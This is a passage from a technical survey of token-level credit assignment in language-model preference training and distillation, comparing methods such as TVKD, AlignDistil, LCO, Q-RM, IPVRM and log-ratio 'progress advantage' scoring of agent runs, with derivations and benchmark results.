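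TVKD is DPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. Kwon and colleagues show that, for each pair, its gradient has the same direction as DPO's and differs only in size. The student's reference model already has a similar effect in DPO. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the reference model's log-probabilities add a constant offset to each pair, which TVKD's margin adjusts. TVKD can supply the missing strength of a preference, but it doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

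The cancellation also undermines the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without discounting, the shaping theorem requires the potential to have the same value wherever a response ends. If the potential met that condition, the bracket would be zero and TVKD would be identical to DPO. Whenever the margin has an effect, it favours responses whose final state the teacher values more, which can change the optimal policy.

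The final value may not carry information about quality either. In theory, the soft value after the last token is zero. The value computed from the logits also depends on a constant that doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities, so two teachers with identical probabilities could give different margins. Kwon and colleagues found that the sum of $\psi$ was higher for the preferred response 25.82% of the time, against 19.56% for log-probabilities. They present this as an improvement, but guessing would give 50%, so the signal as they measured it ranks the two responses incorrectly more often than not.

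TVKD nevertheless scored better than DPO and ADPA in the paper's experiments. With LLaMA-3.1-8B teaching LLaMA-3.2-1B, its MT-Bench scores were 3.97 on DPO-MIX-7K and 3.98 on HelpSteer2, against 3.70 and 3.77 for DPO. On HelpSteer2, the score fell to 3.73 when the teacher had no preference training, which suggests that the value does contain some information from the teacher's DPO training. The gains over DPO were smaller for other pairs of models: 0.11 for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA student, 0.10 for a Mistral-7B teacher with the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA student, and 0.01 for the same teacher with a 500-million-parameter student.

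Replacing the value with the teacher's log-probability for each token lowered the MT-Bench score on DPO-MIX-7K from 3.97 to 3.43. Kwon and colleagues see this as support for using a potential. The result also agrees with Gao and colleagues' ablation, in which a teacher's raw log-probabilities were a poor substitute for the change caused by preference training.

### AlignDistil: the DPO reward as a target distribution

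Zhang and colleagues keep the KL penalty that ADPA leaves out. They take the log-ratio of a DPO model to its reference model as the reward, scaled by $\beta_0$, and maximise it with a penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\beta_0\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

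They state that this is equivalent to minimising $\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ over the student's own text, where the logits of the target $\pi^*$ are

$$z^* = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\,z_{\mathrm{dpo}} + \Big(1-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\Big)\,z_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

As in RTO, the target is the DPO model if $\beta = \beta_0$ and lies beyond it if $\beta$ is smaller. Reinforcement learning becomes distillation from a synthetic teacher. Every token in the vocabulary has a definite target probability, and the objective doesn't reward collapsing onto a single token.

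The proof has a gap when $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ differ. Turning the weighted logits into probabilities requires a normalising term, which Zhang and colleagues drop as a constant. The term is constant across tokens but varies between prefixes, and the student's choices determine which prefixes come next. In the earlier example with two-token responses, *aa* has a reward of 2, *ab* has 0, and *ba* and *bb* have 1, and the DPO optimum starts with *a* 61% of the time. With $\beta_0/\beta = 2$, the true optimum would start with *a* 79% of the time, but the token-by-token target gives 70%. The target gives too little probability to tokens whose benefit comes later. It is still a sensible target, but it does not solve the original problem exactly.

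The method in use differs in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues train a reverse DPO model with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, and use it in place of the reference model in the reward. They also measure the penalty from the DPO model. Second, they let the weight vary by position:

$$z^*_t = z^{\mathrm{dpo}}_t + \alpha_t\,\big(z^{\mathrm{dpo}}_t - z^{\mathrm{rev}}_t\big).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is proportional to the total variation distance between the two models' distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Where the two models agree, the student just copies the DPO model. With the factor of 15 used for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a distance of 0.1 gives $\alpha_t = 1.5$.

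The DPO model, the reverse model and the student all start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, so there is no large teacher. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Method | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.10 | 12.57 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6.42 | 14.35 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 10.72 | 14.09 |
| PPO | 4.86 | 18.06 |
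| RTO, an early version | 8.92 | 16.54 |
| AlignDistil on the dataset's preferred responses | 11.79 | 21.16 |
| AlignDistil on the student's own responses | 12.93 | 19.45 |

AlignDistil improved on the DPO model that supplied its signal, so a small model can learn more from preference data than it does through DPO alone, even without a larger model's help. Training on the student's own text did not consistently improve results.

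The reverse model contributed part of the gain. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the on-policy version scored 19.45% with the contrastive reward and 16.51% with the ordinary DPO reward. The effect of the varying weight is harder to judge. A constant weight of 2.0 scored 25.17%, compared with 21.16% for the varying weight, but its responses averaged 4,434 in length instead of 2,424. Zhang and colleagues regard this as over-optimisation, which seems fair, although the benchmark's length correction evidently didn't account for it.

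In a separate test with the same reward and penalty, matching whole distributions converged more than twice as fast as policy-gradient training on rewards for the sampled tokens. Training on one reward for the whole response was slowest. Gao and colleagues had found the same order in their comparison with PPO.

### Logits Convex Optimization

A method from March 2026, by a group that includes one of ADPA's authors, also replaces the expected advantage with a target. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) starts from the problem of maximising the expected advantage at each prefix with a KL penalty for leaving $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that wrote the text. The solution is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,e^{A/\beta}$ after normalisation, as in advantage-weighted regression. One set of logits that produces it is

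$$z^*(s,a) = z_{\mathrm{old}}(s,a) + \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}.$$

Logits Convex Optimization (LCO) fits the student to this target with one of three losses. LCO-MSE uses the squared error between logits. LCO-LCH uses the log-cosh error, which is nearly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few wrong advantages distort the fit less. LCO-KLD uses the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. By default, the advantage is the log-ratio of a larger DPO-trained model to its reference model, as in ADPA.

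The argument for fitting a target concerns the shape of the loss. A loss is convex in the logits if it curves upward in every direction, so that a step against the gradient leads towards the minimum. The log-likelihood loss of ordinary fine-tuning is convex, but PPO's loss is not. When PPO lowers the probability $\pi$ of a bad token, the gradient for its logit is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. As the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, this factor grows from 0.09 to 0.25, so updates get larger as training progresses. PPO's clipping eventually stops these updates, but in the paper's experiments, gradients began to fluctuate widely after about 6,000 steps and accuracy fell.

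ADPA's expected advantage isn't convex in the logits either, and it has a related weakness with rare tokens. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.001, and that token has an advantage of 3 while all others have zero. With $\gamma = 1$, ADPA pushes the token's logit by about 0.003. LCO-KLD pushes each logit by the difference between the target and current probabilities, which is about 0.019 for this token with $\beta = 1$. This push fades as the student approaches the target.

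The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. All the methods listed below ordinary fine-tuning learned from the same kind of DPO-trained model, except GRPO, whose reward the comparison does not specify in detail. GKD and MiniLLM are on-policy distillation methods that imitate the teacher's probabilities.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-trained teacher (7B and 8B) | 58.30 | 69.20 |
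| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.60 | 58.80 |
| PPO | 55.40 | 67.80 |
| GRPO | 57.79 | 67.60 |
| MiniLLM | 55.20 | 66.30 |
| GKD | 56.40 | 67.70 |
| LCO-MSE | 59.20 | 67.20 |
| LCO-LCH | 61.40 | 69.40 |
| LCO-KLD | 60.80 | 73.20 |

LCO-KLD beat plain imitation of the same teacher by at least 4.4 points, and both students outperformed their larger teacher. Learning from a log-ratio makes this possible because the student applies the teacher's improvement to its own abilities instead of copying the teacher's distribution. Instruction-following gains were less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, LCO-KLD's length-controlled win rate was 5.7 points higher than PPO's with Qwen-3-4B, but the two methods tied with Llama-3.2-3B.

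A further experiment separated the effect of the loss from the effect of having advantages for more tokens. When only the tokens the student had sampled were given advantages, and all others were set to zero, Qwen-3-1.7B reached 64.70% on MATH500 with LCO-LCH, against 55.20% with PPO. Much of LCO's lead therefore comes from how the student fits the advantages. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation of ADPA's lead over PPO, which is that ADPA also uses the advantages of unsampled tokens.

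LCO's target gives each round of training a definite end point, but the next round measures its penalty from the updated student, so the student can drift as it does in advantage-weighted regression. Some of this drift helps, since sampling directly from the first target, without further rounds, gave only 51.30% on MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-3B. The theory gives no rule for when to stop, and it assumes a model with so many parameters that training barely moves any of them. LCO's developers say this assumption may not hold for smaller models.

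## Whether log-ratios credit the right tokens, 2025 to 2026

RTO, ADPA and LCO all use the log-ratio of a preference-trained model to its earlier version as an estimate of each token's advantage. Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2024 that a policy with the right log-ratios exists, and their examples with planted errors suggest that training can come close to it, but neither result shows how often training does. From 2025, several groups studied this and got conflicting results. Log-ratios did badly at ranking reworded answers and at finding the wrong step in a solution, but well at picking the best of several attempts by an agent.

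### One preference, two ways to share the credit

This example again uses responses of two tokens, each either a or b, with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$. If the data show only that people choose aa over bb 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, then two quite different models fit the data equally well.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a as first token | 0.731 | 0.500 |
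| Probability of a after a | 0.500 | 0.815 |
| Probability of b after b | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Log-ratios of the two tokens in aa | +0.38, 0 | 0, +0.49 |
| Log-ratios of the two tokens in bb | −0.62, 0 | 0, −0.51 |
| Predicted preference for aa over bb | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted preference for ab over ba | 73% | 21% |

Model 1 gives all the credit to the first token and Model 2 gives it all to the second, but the DPO loss is the same for both. Comparing ab with ba would distinguish them, but a preference dataset usually has only two responses per prompt. If each response is 300 tokens long, one label constrains the sum of 600 log-ratios.

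The solution that training finds depends on the network. If every logit had its own parameter, the first gradient step from the reference model would put two thirds of the gap on the first token and one third on the second, regardless of what people had in mind. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it can learn from other pairs which kinds of token matter, but also that a certain phrase or layout tends to go with good answers.

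### Explicit and implicit reward models on the same data

An implicit reward model scores a response by its log-ratio. An explicit one has an extra linear layer that turns the language model's internal representation of the whole response into a score. Earlier work had found that implicit reward models rank unseen responses less accurately than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) by training both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss.

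Their theory is easiest to follow when each response is a single token and training changes only the output layer, which holds one vector per token. The loss then depends on the difference between the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens, so each update changes only those two tokens' vectors. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep the same relative probability however long training lasts, and the implicit reward model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the internal representations of good answers resemble one another.

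With longer responses, an implicit reward model can be less accurate than random guessing. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, often its synonyms. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.4 and some third word 0.1. A small gradient step that raises the log-probability of "agree" by 0.42 units lowers that of "concur" by 0.48, although a reader would expect a reward for agreeing to raise both.

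Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers as the preferred responses and four disagreeing ones as the rejected responses. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still always right. The implicit models had learned the wording instead of the meaning and were right about 2% of the time, so they almost always ranked the disagreeing answer higher.

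The effect was milder on ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
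| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models' lead on mathematics and code after training on chat is an exception, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. The most worrying result for using log-ratios as rewards is the mathematics result from another benchmark, where a model that ranked 97% of its own kind of solutions correctly was close to guessing when the solutions looked different.

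Razin and colleagues reject other researchers' suggestion that implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$ and the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can achieve this margin and still produce a correct answer fewer than three times in a trillion.

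They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model built on Pythia-1B distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route. Further tests ruled out two other explanations, the use of representations from the middle of a response and the subtraction of the reference model's log-probability.

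All these accuracies are for whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about token credit. If a response's total score depends on wording, some of its token scores must too. The accuracies matter less when the reward model scores text very similar to its training data. Dependence on wording is a greater risk when a teacher scores each word from a student whose style differs from the teacher's training text.

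### Line breaks and dollar amounts

Two months earlier, *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported how a DPO model's log-ratios rewarded tokens in a grade-school word problem. The log-ratios gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, but not to amounts such as \$7 and \$133, which determined the answer. This single example was chosen to make a point, as were the planted errors in the 2024 summaries.

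Their objection to log-ratios is that one set of probabilities has to do two jobs. A model can be confident of a wrong token, and the division by the reference model's probability can produce extreme scores. They therefore train a separate model, Q-RM, that only scores. It gives each token a logit $Z(s,a)$, and the loss for a preference pair compares the average logits of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Q\text{-}RM}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y_w} Z(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y_l} Z(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \gamma\Big),$$

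where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses and $\gamma$ is a constant, for example 2.

Like DPO's, the derivation starts from the soft-optimal policy, but with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. It then drops the term that makes the probabilities sum to one. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that the best policy is nearly certain of each token, which makes the term almost vanish. They report that this assumption is roughly true of models that start from a fine-tuned checkpoint. It suits essays less well, because many next words are equally good. They also treat $\gamma$ as the same for all pairs, although in the derivation it varies with the lengths and the largest logits.

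Q-RM doesn't solve the identification problem. Its loss constrains only an average over each response, so in the two-token example it can credit either token. Its scores at a prefix aren't normalised, which leaves them even less constrained than log-ratios. Any improvement must come from what a network learns more easily when it doesn't also have to generate text.

Q-RM nevertheless improved training by a large margin. On mathematics problems, PPO with Q-RM averaged 5.85 points more than PPO with a reward model for whole responses, and 4.56 points more than PPO with a token-level process reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, training reached its best result 12 times faster with Q-RM than with the whole-response model. Chen and colleagues also found that a whole-response reward model could rank responses more accurately than Q-RM and still produce a worse policy. Ranking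 accuracy, which Razin and colleagues measured, is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward trains a model.

*Se-DPO* answers the criticism about line breaks by arguing that such scores reflect an early stage of DPO training. Its method weights each token's log-ratio and lets the weights change during training. In one run, the weights at the first measurement had a correlation of 0.493 with their final values, and only 33.6% of the tokens that started in the top fifth were still there at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. Scores from an early checkpoint would therefore be a poor guide to those of the finished model. But the correlation has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, because that checkpoint is compared with itself, and the scores could just as easily settle on the wrong tokens.

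The weights come from a calculation about noise. Suppose each token's log-ratio is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$. Among weights that preserve the total signal $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$, the ones that make the sum least noisy are

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

A token whose log-ratio has twice the variance should get half the weight. The variance of the log-ratio over later checkpoints rose with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The simple formula fails where the reference model is almost certain, so a small network combines the two signals into a weight.

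With Llama-3-8B and preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM, these weights raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, while fixed weights reached only 41.2%. However, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The AlpacaEval result is evidence that current log-ratios contain useful information about which tokens matter. It is weak evidence that they are accurate for any particular token, because each weight grows with the size of the model's own log-ratio and could reinforce a mistake.

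### Asking every prefix to predict success

Where a verifier can check answers, one can train a log-ratio on correctness instead of preferences. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this idea as the Implicit PRM, a process reward model that needs no labels on steps. Let $u_t$ be the running sum of log-ratios after $t$ tokens,

$$u_t = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

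where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss on a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -R\log\sigma(u_T) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(u_T)\big).$$

After training, $u_t$ serves as the value of a prefix, and the change in $u_t$ over a step is that step's score. The method beat existing process reward models on the MATH benchmark with far fewer resources. Adding responses per problem helped more than adding problems. Adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no further gain, which could mean that outcomes already contain the same information. The labels could also have been too noisy to help, because Math-Shepherd estimates them by sampling continuations.

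Only the total $u_T$ appears in this loss, so the division among steps is as weakly identified as in DPO. The Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) of Gao and colleagues keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R\log\sigma\Big(\frac{u_t}{t}-m\Big) + (1-R)\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\frac{u_t}{t}+m\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

Dividing by $t$ stops the score from growing just because the text gets longer, and the margin $m$ pushes the scores of prefixes from correct and incorrect solutions further apart. Every prefix gets the final outcome as its label. That outcome is a fair sample of what happens from the prefix, even though a wrong solution usually starts with correct steps. If 7 of 10 solutions that pass through similar prefixes succeed, the loss without a margin is lowest when the score corresponds to a 70% chance of success.

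IPVRM credits the right tokens to the extent that solutions share prefixes or the network recognises similar prefixes. If the data contain only a correct response *aa* and an incorrect response *bb*, IPVRM credits the first token of *aa*, because the label already applies there. It needs an incorrect response that starts with *a* to learn otherwise.

The log-ratio form also caps the average score on text generated by the reference model at zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success. But on an easy problem, the true chance may be 90% from nearly every prefix. The version that Gao and colleagues update during reinforcement learning adds the problem's observed log-odds of success as a separate term, which should largely remove this restriction.

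For training, IPVRM takes the difference $u_t - u_{t-1}$ as the advantage of a token. That difference is simply the token's scaled log-ratio, the same quantity that DPO yields. What IPVRM changes is how the model learns it. The averaging leaves a trace, though. If $v_t = u_t/t$ is the score that the loss trains, then

$$u_t - u_{t-1} = v_{t-1} + t\,(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

A token that leaves the predicted success unchanged should have an advantage of zero, but here it gets $v_{t-1}$, which is positive in a promising solution. This offset is the same for every candidate at a prefix, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Gao and colleagues standardise the values before use and state that the difference is not a change in probability.

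The table compares reward models built on Qwen3-0.6B. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the wrong step in a solution. The second column gives the accuracy of the reward model's top-ranked solution out of 4, 16 or 64. The last column gives accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after GRPO training that uses a verifier and adds token-level advantages from the reward model.

| Source of token credit | ProcessBench F1 | Best of several | After reinforcement learning |
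|---|---|---|---|
| None, verifier only | – | – | 14.5 |
| DPO log-ratios | 27.8 | 26.3 | 14.0 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 25.1 | 13.3 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 27.1 | – |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 | 16.3 |
| IPVRM, with updates to unsampled tokens | – | – | 16.7 |

For this small model, assigning token credit with log-ratios from DPO or the Implicit PRM was worse than assigning none. The log-ratios ranked whole solutions almost as well as IPVRM and failed mainly at locating errors. All the reward models had trained on solutions with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions lack. Part of the failure is therefore probably due to the sensitivity to surface form that Razin and colleagues describe.

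The gap between DPO log-ratios and IPVRM narrows as models get larger. On Qwen3-8B, DPO log-ratios scored 42.4 on ProcessBench and IPVRM scored 45.6. Training with DPO log-ratios gave 34.3, slightly more than the 33.5 from the verifier alone. This fits ADPA's premise that a larger teacher's log-ratios are more useful than a small model's.

Some of the result in the last row, for a method called DistRL, comes from how Gao and colleagues update the reward model. As the policy improves, most of its answers to easy problems are correct, and a reward model that trains on them without correction soon does no better than chance. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues give more weight to the rarer outcome for each problem. Without these corrections, DistRL scored 14.7 with the Implicit PRM and 15.4 with IPVRM. The corrections added another 1.3 points, about twice the gain from the new loss.

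One of their tests checks whether token credit predicts success. They stopped solutions at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each, and had the model finish the solution once from each token, which gave 2,500 continuations. The correlation between the one-token advantage and success was 0.02. Even a good estimate would have a low correlation in this test, because one token rarely decides a solution and a single continuation is a noisy measure. If typical tokens change the chance of success by 5 percentage points, a perfect estimate would have a correlation of about 0.1. But with this much data, 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero. The accumulated score of the prefix did predict success moderately well.

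Gao and colleagues conclude that the token advantages steer the policy towards text that the reward model scores highly, and that the verifier has to account for longer-term outcomes. Their conclusion is hard to dispute. Training improved, but the results don't show that crediting the right tokens was the reason.

### When the world answers back

The most favourable evidence comes from agents, although the theory at first seems to fit them less well. An agent's text includes replies from tools and users, which the agent doesn't control. Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that the randomness of these replies adds a term to the sum at each step, so the log-ratios of a run no longer add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt.

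In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the log-ratio can still be read as an advantage. The formula $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = Q - V$ comes from solving for the best policy at one state, and $Q$ is already averaged over whatever may happen next, so no terms have to cancel. They call the log-ratio the progress advantage.

For example, suppose an agent calls a refund tool that works 70% of the time, and the task then ends with a reward of 1 if the tool works and 0 if it fails. The scaled log-ratio of the call is $0.7 - V(s)$ in both cases. This is the correct advantage because the agent made the same decision each time, but it can't be the reward, which depends on the outcome. Knox and colleagues' regret model treats buying a winning lottery ticket the same way.

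The log-ratio is better suited to judging decisions than to predicting results, because it leaves out luck and how hard the situation was to begin with. An agent can make good choices throughout a task it had little chance of completing.

### Choosing among runs, predicting failure, locating errors

Oh and colleagues did no training for their main tests. They computed log-ratios on the agents' text using released models and earlier checkpoints published by the same developers, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In the first test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and they used the score to pick one attempt. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks covering tool calling, online shopping, office tasks and airline customer service.

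| Way of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One attempt without random sampling | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained process reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| A perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Choosing among attempts by progress advantage closes about half the gap between an average attempt and a perfect choice. On shopping tasks, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 21% to 42%, but on tool calling and office tasks it did no better than a single attempt without random sampling.

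These figures are somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of rules for turning token scores into step scores and step scores into a run score, then reported the best combination for each setting. When they used one combination for all settings, the progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods. But they chose that combination using the same results, so a new user should expect worse results.

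The second test was to predict whether a customer service agent's run had succeeded. The measure is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four models, the progress advantage scored 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.67 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read and judged each run, scored 0.64 on airline tasks and 0.82 on retail tasks. The airline results are very uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. For Qwen3-14B, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

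It is also unclear how much of this predictive power comes from the advantage. Over the same eight settings, the log-ratio averaged 0.732, compared with 0.695 for log-probabilities from the earlier checkpoint alone and 0.679 for those from the final model alone. Either model's log-probabilities therefore provide most of the predictive power, and the log-ratio adds a modest but fairly consistent amount.

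Successful and failed runs had different scores from the first steps on airline tasks, but similar scores until the very end on retail tasks, where the best rule used only the last step. By then the run often shows whether the order went through, so the retail score may reflect the result more than the decisions that led to it.

The third test comes closest to credit assignment. It uses 184 failed runs of teams of agents, each labeled with the step where it went decisively wrong. The predicted step is the one with the lowest score. General-purpose reward models did badly. On the runs from a hand-built system, the progress advantage came close to AgenTracer, a model trained for this task. GPT-4o wrote all the runs, so the log-ratios worked to some degree even on another model's text.

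### How much the reference model matters

For most of these models, reinforcement learning did not start from the earlier checkpoint, so the log-ratio includes every change between that checkpoint and the final model, such as learning to follow a chat format. To measure how much this hurts, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference model. For each of 64 starting positions, they used the log-ratio to pick one of 128 attempts.

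In Sokoban, a box-pushing game where every move has a predictable result, scoring with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. Using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's base model as the reference improved on a random pick by only 4.1 points, and blending the parameters of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references gave a similar improvement and stayed far below a perfect choice, as one would expect of a score that does not account for luck.

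The Sokoban result is the clearest evidence in favour of log-ratios, because nothing else in the comparison changes. It covers one small game and whole attempts rather than single tokens, but it suggests that much of the noise in other experiments comes from using the wrong reference model. Anyone who trains their own teacher can avoid this by keeping the earlier checkpoint, as ADPA does by design.

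### What clipping does not guarantee

The advantage reading assumes a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. Many recent reinforcement learning methods drop the penalty and rely on PPO's clipping alone. Oh and colleagues argue that the reading also applies to these methods. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. If $\rho$ stays between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for every token at every prefix, then the KL divergence between the models is at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$, because for small changes the divergence is about half the average of $(\rho-1)^2$.

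The calculation is correct, but clipped training doesn't satisfy its premise. PPO compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch, and that policy changes every round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of ten rounds ends up 6.2 times as likely as under the reference model, far outside the range that the proof assumes. Clipping also doesn't set a strict limit within a round. It removes the incentive to push a sampled token further, but updates for other tokens can still change that token's probability because all tokens share parameters.

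Even a small distance between the trained model and the reference would not be enough to read the log-ratio as an advantage. The policy must have moved in the right direction by the right amount at every prefix, and a bound on distance does not constrain direction. For example, if the reference gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives 0.55 to the worse one, the divergence is 0.005, well within the bound of 0.02, but the worse action has a positive log-ratio.

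If training without a penalty were run to convergence, it would put all the probability on the best action. That action's log-ratio would then be $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is 0.11 if the reference model chose it 90% of the time and 2.30 if it chose it 10% of the time. The log-ratio would therefore measure how unlikely the action was under the reference model, not how much the choice affected the outcome.

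If each round of training solved a problem with a KL penalty measured from the latest policy, as in advantage-weighted regression, the log-ratio to the original reference would be a scaled sum of the advantages from all rounds, plus a constant for each prefix. Clipped updates resemble this only loosely, but the resemblance explains why their log-ratios can still be informative without being the optimal advantage. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can check how close a released model is to the optimum.

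### Where log-ratios can be trusted

Log-ratios work best when summed over a long text and used to compare several attempts at the same task by the same model. This is because preference training constrains the sum, errors on single tokens partly cancel, and the task is equally difficult for every attempt. Log-ratios work worst for scoring a single step in text with an unfamiliar format.

The training method probably matters as well. Reinforcement learning samples many responses to each prompt, and some of them start the same way and then diverge. Comparing those responses shows which tokens deserve credit. DPO usually trains on one fixed pair per prompt. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same model and data, so the better results with agents could also come from the easier test.

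How much wrong token credit harms training depends on what else constrains the policy. When a verifier or reward model sets the final reward and log-ratios only shape it, as in one variant of RTO, wrong credit can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. ADPA has no such final reward, so the student learns from a mistaken score unless the fine-tuning term happens to oppose it.

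## Scoring the student's own text with a teacher, 2025 to 2026

On-policy distillation also gives each token of a student's text a log-ratio, but it compares the teacher with the student, whereas ADPA compares a preference-trained teacher with an earlier version of itself. The student generates a response, the teacher computes the probability of each token, and training favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did. The two signals can be identical when training starts and have opposite signs later.

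### From a divergence to a token weight

The aim is to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ over whole responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, derive the gradient. The parameters affect both which responses the student writes and the logarithm inside the brackets, so the product rule gives two terms:

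$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)} + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. In the first, $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which turns the sum into an average over the student's own responses. Now write $\delta_t = \log\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the log-ratio of teacher to student at one token. Splitting the response into tokens pairs every $\delta_{t'}$ with every $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Pairs in which $t'$ comes before $t$ average to zero, since an earlier log-ratio doesn't depend on the current token and so acts as a baseline. What remains is

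$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{t'\ge t}\delta_{t'}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

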